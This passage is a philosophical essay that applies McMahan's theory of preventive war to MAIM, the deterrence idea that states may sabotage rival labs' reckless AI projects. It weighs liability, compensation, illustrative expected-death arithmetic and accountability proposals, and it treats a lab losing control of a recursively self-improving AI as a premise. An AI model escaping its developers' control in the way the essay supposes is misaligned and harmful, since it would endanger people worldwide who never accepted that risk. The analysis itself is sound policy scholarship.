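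Shue (2005), in a reply to Luban, asks whether a policy of striking first makes the state that adopts it safer or puts it in more danger. For AI, the answer depends largely on whether rivals respond by holding back or by preparing to strike first themselves.

### Whether people who have done no wrong can be liable

McMahan asks when people become "liable" to attack, meaning that they have lost the right not to be attacked through their own conduct. He thinks the imminence of an attack matters mainly as evidence that harm is coming. All defence is against future harm, and an attack planned for next week can be more certain than one already under way.

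In McMahan's Paralysis Case, you are about to be completely paralysed for a time, and an enemy has worked out a detailed plan to kill you while you are helpless. The police don't believe you, and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill the enemy now, because the plan makes the enemy liable to be killed even though the attack has not begun.

In the harder Future Killer Case, a genetic test shows that a five-year-old has a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. McMahan accepts that it might be permissible to lock him up, much as a state quarantines someone with a dangerous disease. But detaining him would still wrong the boy, who has committed no offence, and society would owe him compensation.

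An owner who plans to use its AI to disarm a rival is like the enemy in the Paralysis Case, while an owner whose project is merely powerful is more like the child. If a rival sabotaged the merely powerful project out of necessity, it would owe the owner compensation. It would owe at least as much if it sabotaged a harmless project that it had mistaken for a dangerous one.

A company could also be at fault for making its project look dangerous, for example by falsely telling investors that it had started a recursion. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan imagines an actor who pretends to be a murderer so convincingly that his audience shoots him, believing they are defending themselves. McMahan finds it hard to believe that a prank could make the actor liable to be killed. But people who knowingly make themselves look dangerous may have less ground for complaint when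 others believe them. The company might deserve less compensation for its ruined computers, though its employees would not have lost their right to life.

### Risk without ill will

A lab that loses control of its AI may never have meant to hurt anyone. McMahan argues that a person can be liable without being at fault. In his example, a freak event sends a careful driver's car toward a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her, because she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk of killing someone. He acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

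A lab that started a recursion would have less excuse than the driver, because it would have had ample warning that it might lose control of the result. The risk would fall on people around the world who had not agreed to it and could do little to protect themselves.

Sabotaging an AI before it has escaped is more like slashing the tyres of a parked car than like a pedestrian disabling a car that is already heading toward him. If any risk were enough to justify sabotage, pedestrians would be justified in disabling every car, and states in sabotaging each other's chemical plants.

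McMahan's work suggests where to draw the line. He imagines someone who is seriously considering a murder, which raises the intended victim's risk of death from almost nothing to 10%. If the only chance to intervene is now, he sees no reason why the innocent person should bear that risk. But considering a murder is already blameworthy, so the same reasoning would apply to a lab only if its conduct were reckless, meaning that the lab imposed a risk far beyond what states normally tolerate from each other and had good reason to know it. Waiting would also have to leave too little time to prevent the harm.

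On those terms, a lab's recklessness can give others a right to interfere, even if the lab hopes to cure cancer. This right depends on the lab's conduct as well as its AI's power, so it is narrower than the right under MAIM. A lab that kept a very capable model under strict control would not be a proper target.

### Private builders and shared machines

McMahan notes that the law forbids individuals to use preventive force partly because the police are supposed to make it unnecessary. Private companies build most of the leading American models, and their government can play the role of the police. If Beijing feared an American lab, it should normally ask Washington to stop the project before trying to sabotage it. If Washington refused, or was paying for the work, it would share responsibility for the risk.

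Responsibility also varies within a company. McMahan bases liability on what people have done, not on their membership of a group. A data centre's cleaners and guards would therefore bear little or no responsibility for a reckless recursion, while executives who knowingly start one may be more responsible than soldiers who know nothing of their government's plans for war. This is uncomfortable, because Delaney lists the assassination of leading researchers among the things China might do. But liability covers only necessary harm, which excludes killing researchers if disabling their computers would stop the work.

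Other customers who share an AI lab's computers bear no responsibility for the threat its project poses. An attack on those computers could disrupt hospitals that rely on them, much as Iran's strikes in the Gulf disrupted banks. A hacker might be able to ruin one training run and leave everything else in the building working, but a missile would be much less selective.

Even careful attackers kill people they did not mean to. McMahan writes that Israel bombed Osirak on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away, and caused no casualties, but most accounts record that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

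### How far up the ladder the right reaches

When the people under attack are not liable, McMahan allows intentional killing only if it prevents a much greater harm, after discounting that harm for uncertainty. He thinks only a near-apocalyptic danger could justify a preventive war in this way. Human extinction would be a great enough harm, but the case for force still depends on how likely extinction is and how far sabotage would reduce the danger.

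Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, or 80 million expected deaths. If sabotage only delays the project, and so reduces the danger by a tenth, it saves eight million lives on average. A missile strike with a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people would kill ten million people on average, so it would do more harm than good. A cyberattack with a 0.01% chance of starting the same war would kill 100,000 people on average and save 80 times as many.

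If the project had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the missile strike would on average save eight times as many people as it killed. These numbers are invented, and experts disagree about the real risk by far more than a factor of ten. A government could therefore justify almost any attack by choosing a high enough estimate.

Espionage is the easiest step to justify because it can reveal whether there is anything to fear. Covert sabotage or a narrow cyberattack could be a fair response to a reckless attempt at recursive AI self-improvement if warnings had failed. Walzer prefers measures short of war when they would be nearly as effective as war, and suggests that limited violence may be "an offer to quarrel within limits".

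To justify bombing a data centre, a state would need much stronger evidence of catastrophe, or signs that the owner intended to attack. The top step of MAIM's escalation ladder, threatening assets unrelated to AI, is the hardest to defend, because carrying out those threats would mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the project and would leave the dangerous computers running.

### Whether the threat is coercive, and who should judge

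Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this description fits the state seeking dominance. Their reply partly answers the charge of coercion, since a state that wants the power to dictate to everyone else has little ground to object when others threaten to stop it. But it assumes that the builder is seeking dominance, which the saboteur would have to prove and often cannot know.

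Coercion is not always wrong, since police use it every day. The charge that MAIM is unilateral is more serious, because the saboteur judges its own case. This is true even if the builder acted just as unilaterally.

Buchanan and Keohane propose a way to hold governments accountable for preventive force. A state that wanted to use it would make a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the UN Security Council. It would also agree in advance to let an impartial body investigate afterwards. If the investigators found the attack unjustified, the attacker would face sanctions. If they upheld its case, the states that had opposed action could face sanctions instead. A state that failed to persuade the Council could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own accountability rules.

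Powerful states might refuse to pay compensation, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest making them deposit the money beforehand. The agreements that ended the Iran hostage crisis in 1981 included a similar arrangement. The Security Council could keep an attacker from vetoing the investigation by deciding in advance to treat it as a procedural matter, which requires nine votes and can't be vetoed.

Requiring a deposit would help with false alarms. A government that had to put down several billion dollars before wrecking a data centre would examine its evidence more carefully, and the money would be available to compensate the owner if the project turned out to be harmless.

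But a public hearing would spoil a covert operation and might expose the spies who had supplied the evidence. Investigators might also be unable to say what a destroyed project would have become, just as experts still disagree about how close Osirak was to producing a bomb. Beijing would probably see a coalition of democracies as a group of American allies.

The proposal's greatest danger is that it bypasses the veto. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit because it is safer if the Council cannot act when great powers are in sharp conflict. A coalition that authorised an attack on China's or America's main AI project would override that safeguard in a confrontation between nuclear powers. The proposal is therefore better suited to a small state's reckless project. Between the great powers, the most useful part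 to keep might be an agreement to pay compensation and accept an investigation after any covert sabotage.

### Whether a state would accept the rule for itself

McMahan says that anyone who proposes conditions for preventive war should be able to accept the consequences of every state applying them. The Bush administration justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly by citing the country's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its history of aggression and its hostile rhetoric. Critics pointed out that the same could be said of the United States.

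The TIME article on MAIM makes some effort to meet this test, since it predicted that China and Russia would threaten American projects too. But expecting an attack is different from accepting that the attacker has a right to make it. An American official might predict that China would sabotage an American lab and still want to retaliate. To accept the rule, the official would have to agree that the sabotage was justified and gave the United States no ground for retaliation.

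States would find it hard to accept a rule that let any rival sabotage a project it believed was too risky. An American president would have to let Vladimir Putin sabotage OpenAI's training runs whenever Putin sincerely feared them. A rule against recursive self-improvement would be easier to accept, because a lab could avoid sabotage by not starting it. A limit set by treaty would be easier still, since both governments would already have agreed to it.

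A government's view of the rule may also depend on whether its own project is ahead or behind. Sabotage is attractive to a state that is behind, so its support for the rule means little unless it would still support the rule if its project were ahead. A state that ran a reckless recursion while sabotaging another state's would clearly fail this test. Publicity might help a little. Buchanan and Keohane observe that members of the World Trade Organization are reluctant to defend their own practices with arguments that other members could later use to justify protectionism.

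According to McMahan, Luban doubts that this test applies to states as simply as it does to people, because states are not obviously moral equals. An American might say that a democracy can be trusted with superintelligence and a dictatorship cannot. That may be true, but McMahan warns that most people believe the threats their own country poses are just and the threats it faces are not. If each government could decide which others to trust, it would probably exempt itself and its friends.

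Even a rule that the United States and China both accepted could be unfair to everyone else. People in Brazil or Kenya could die if either power lost control of a superintelligence, or if the two went to war over one. The Brazilian and Kenyan governments probably could not sabotage either project, so a right to do so would be worth little to them. They would have more reason to support Buchanan and Keohane's scheme if it gave them a say in whether an attack was justified.
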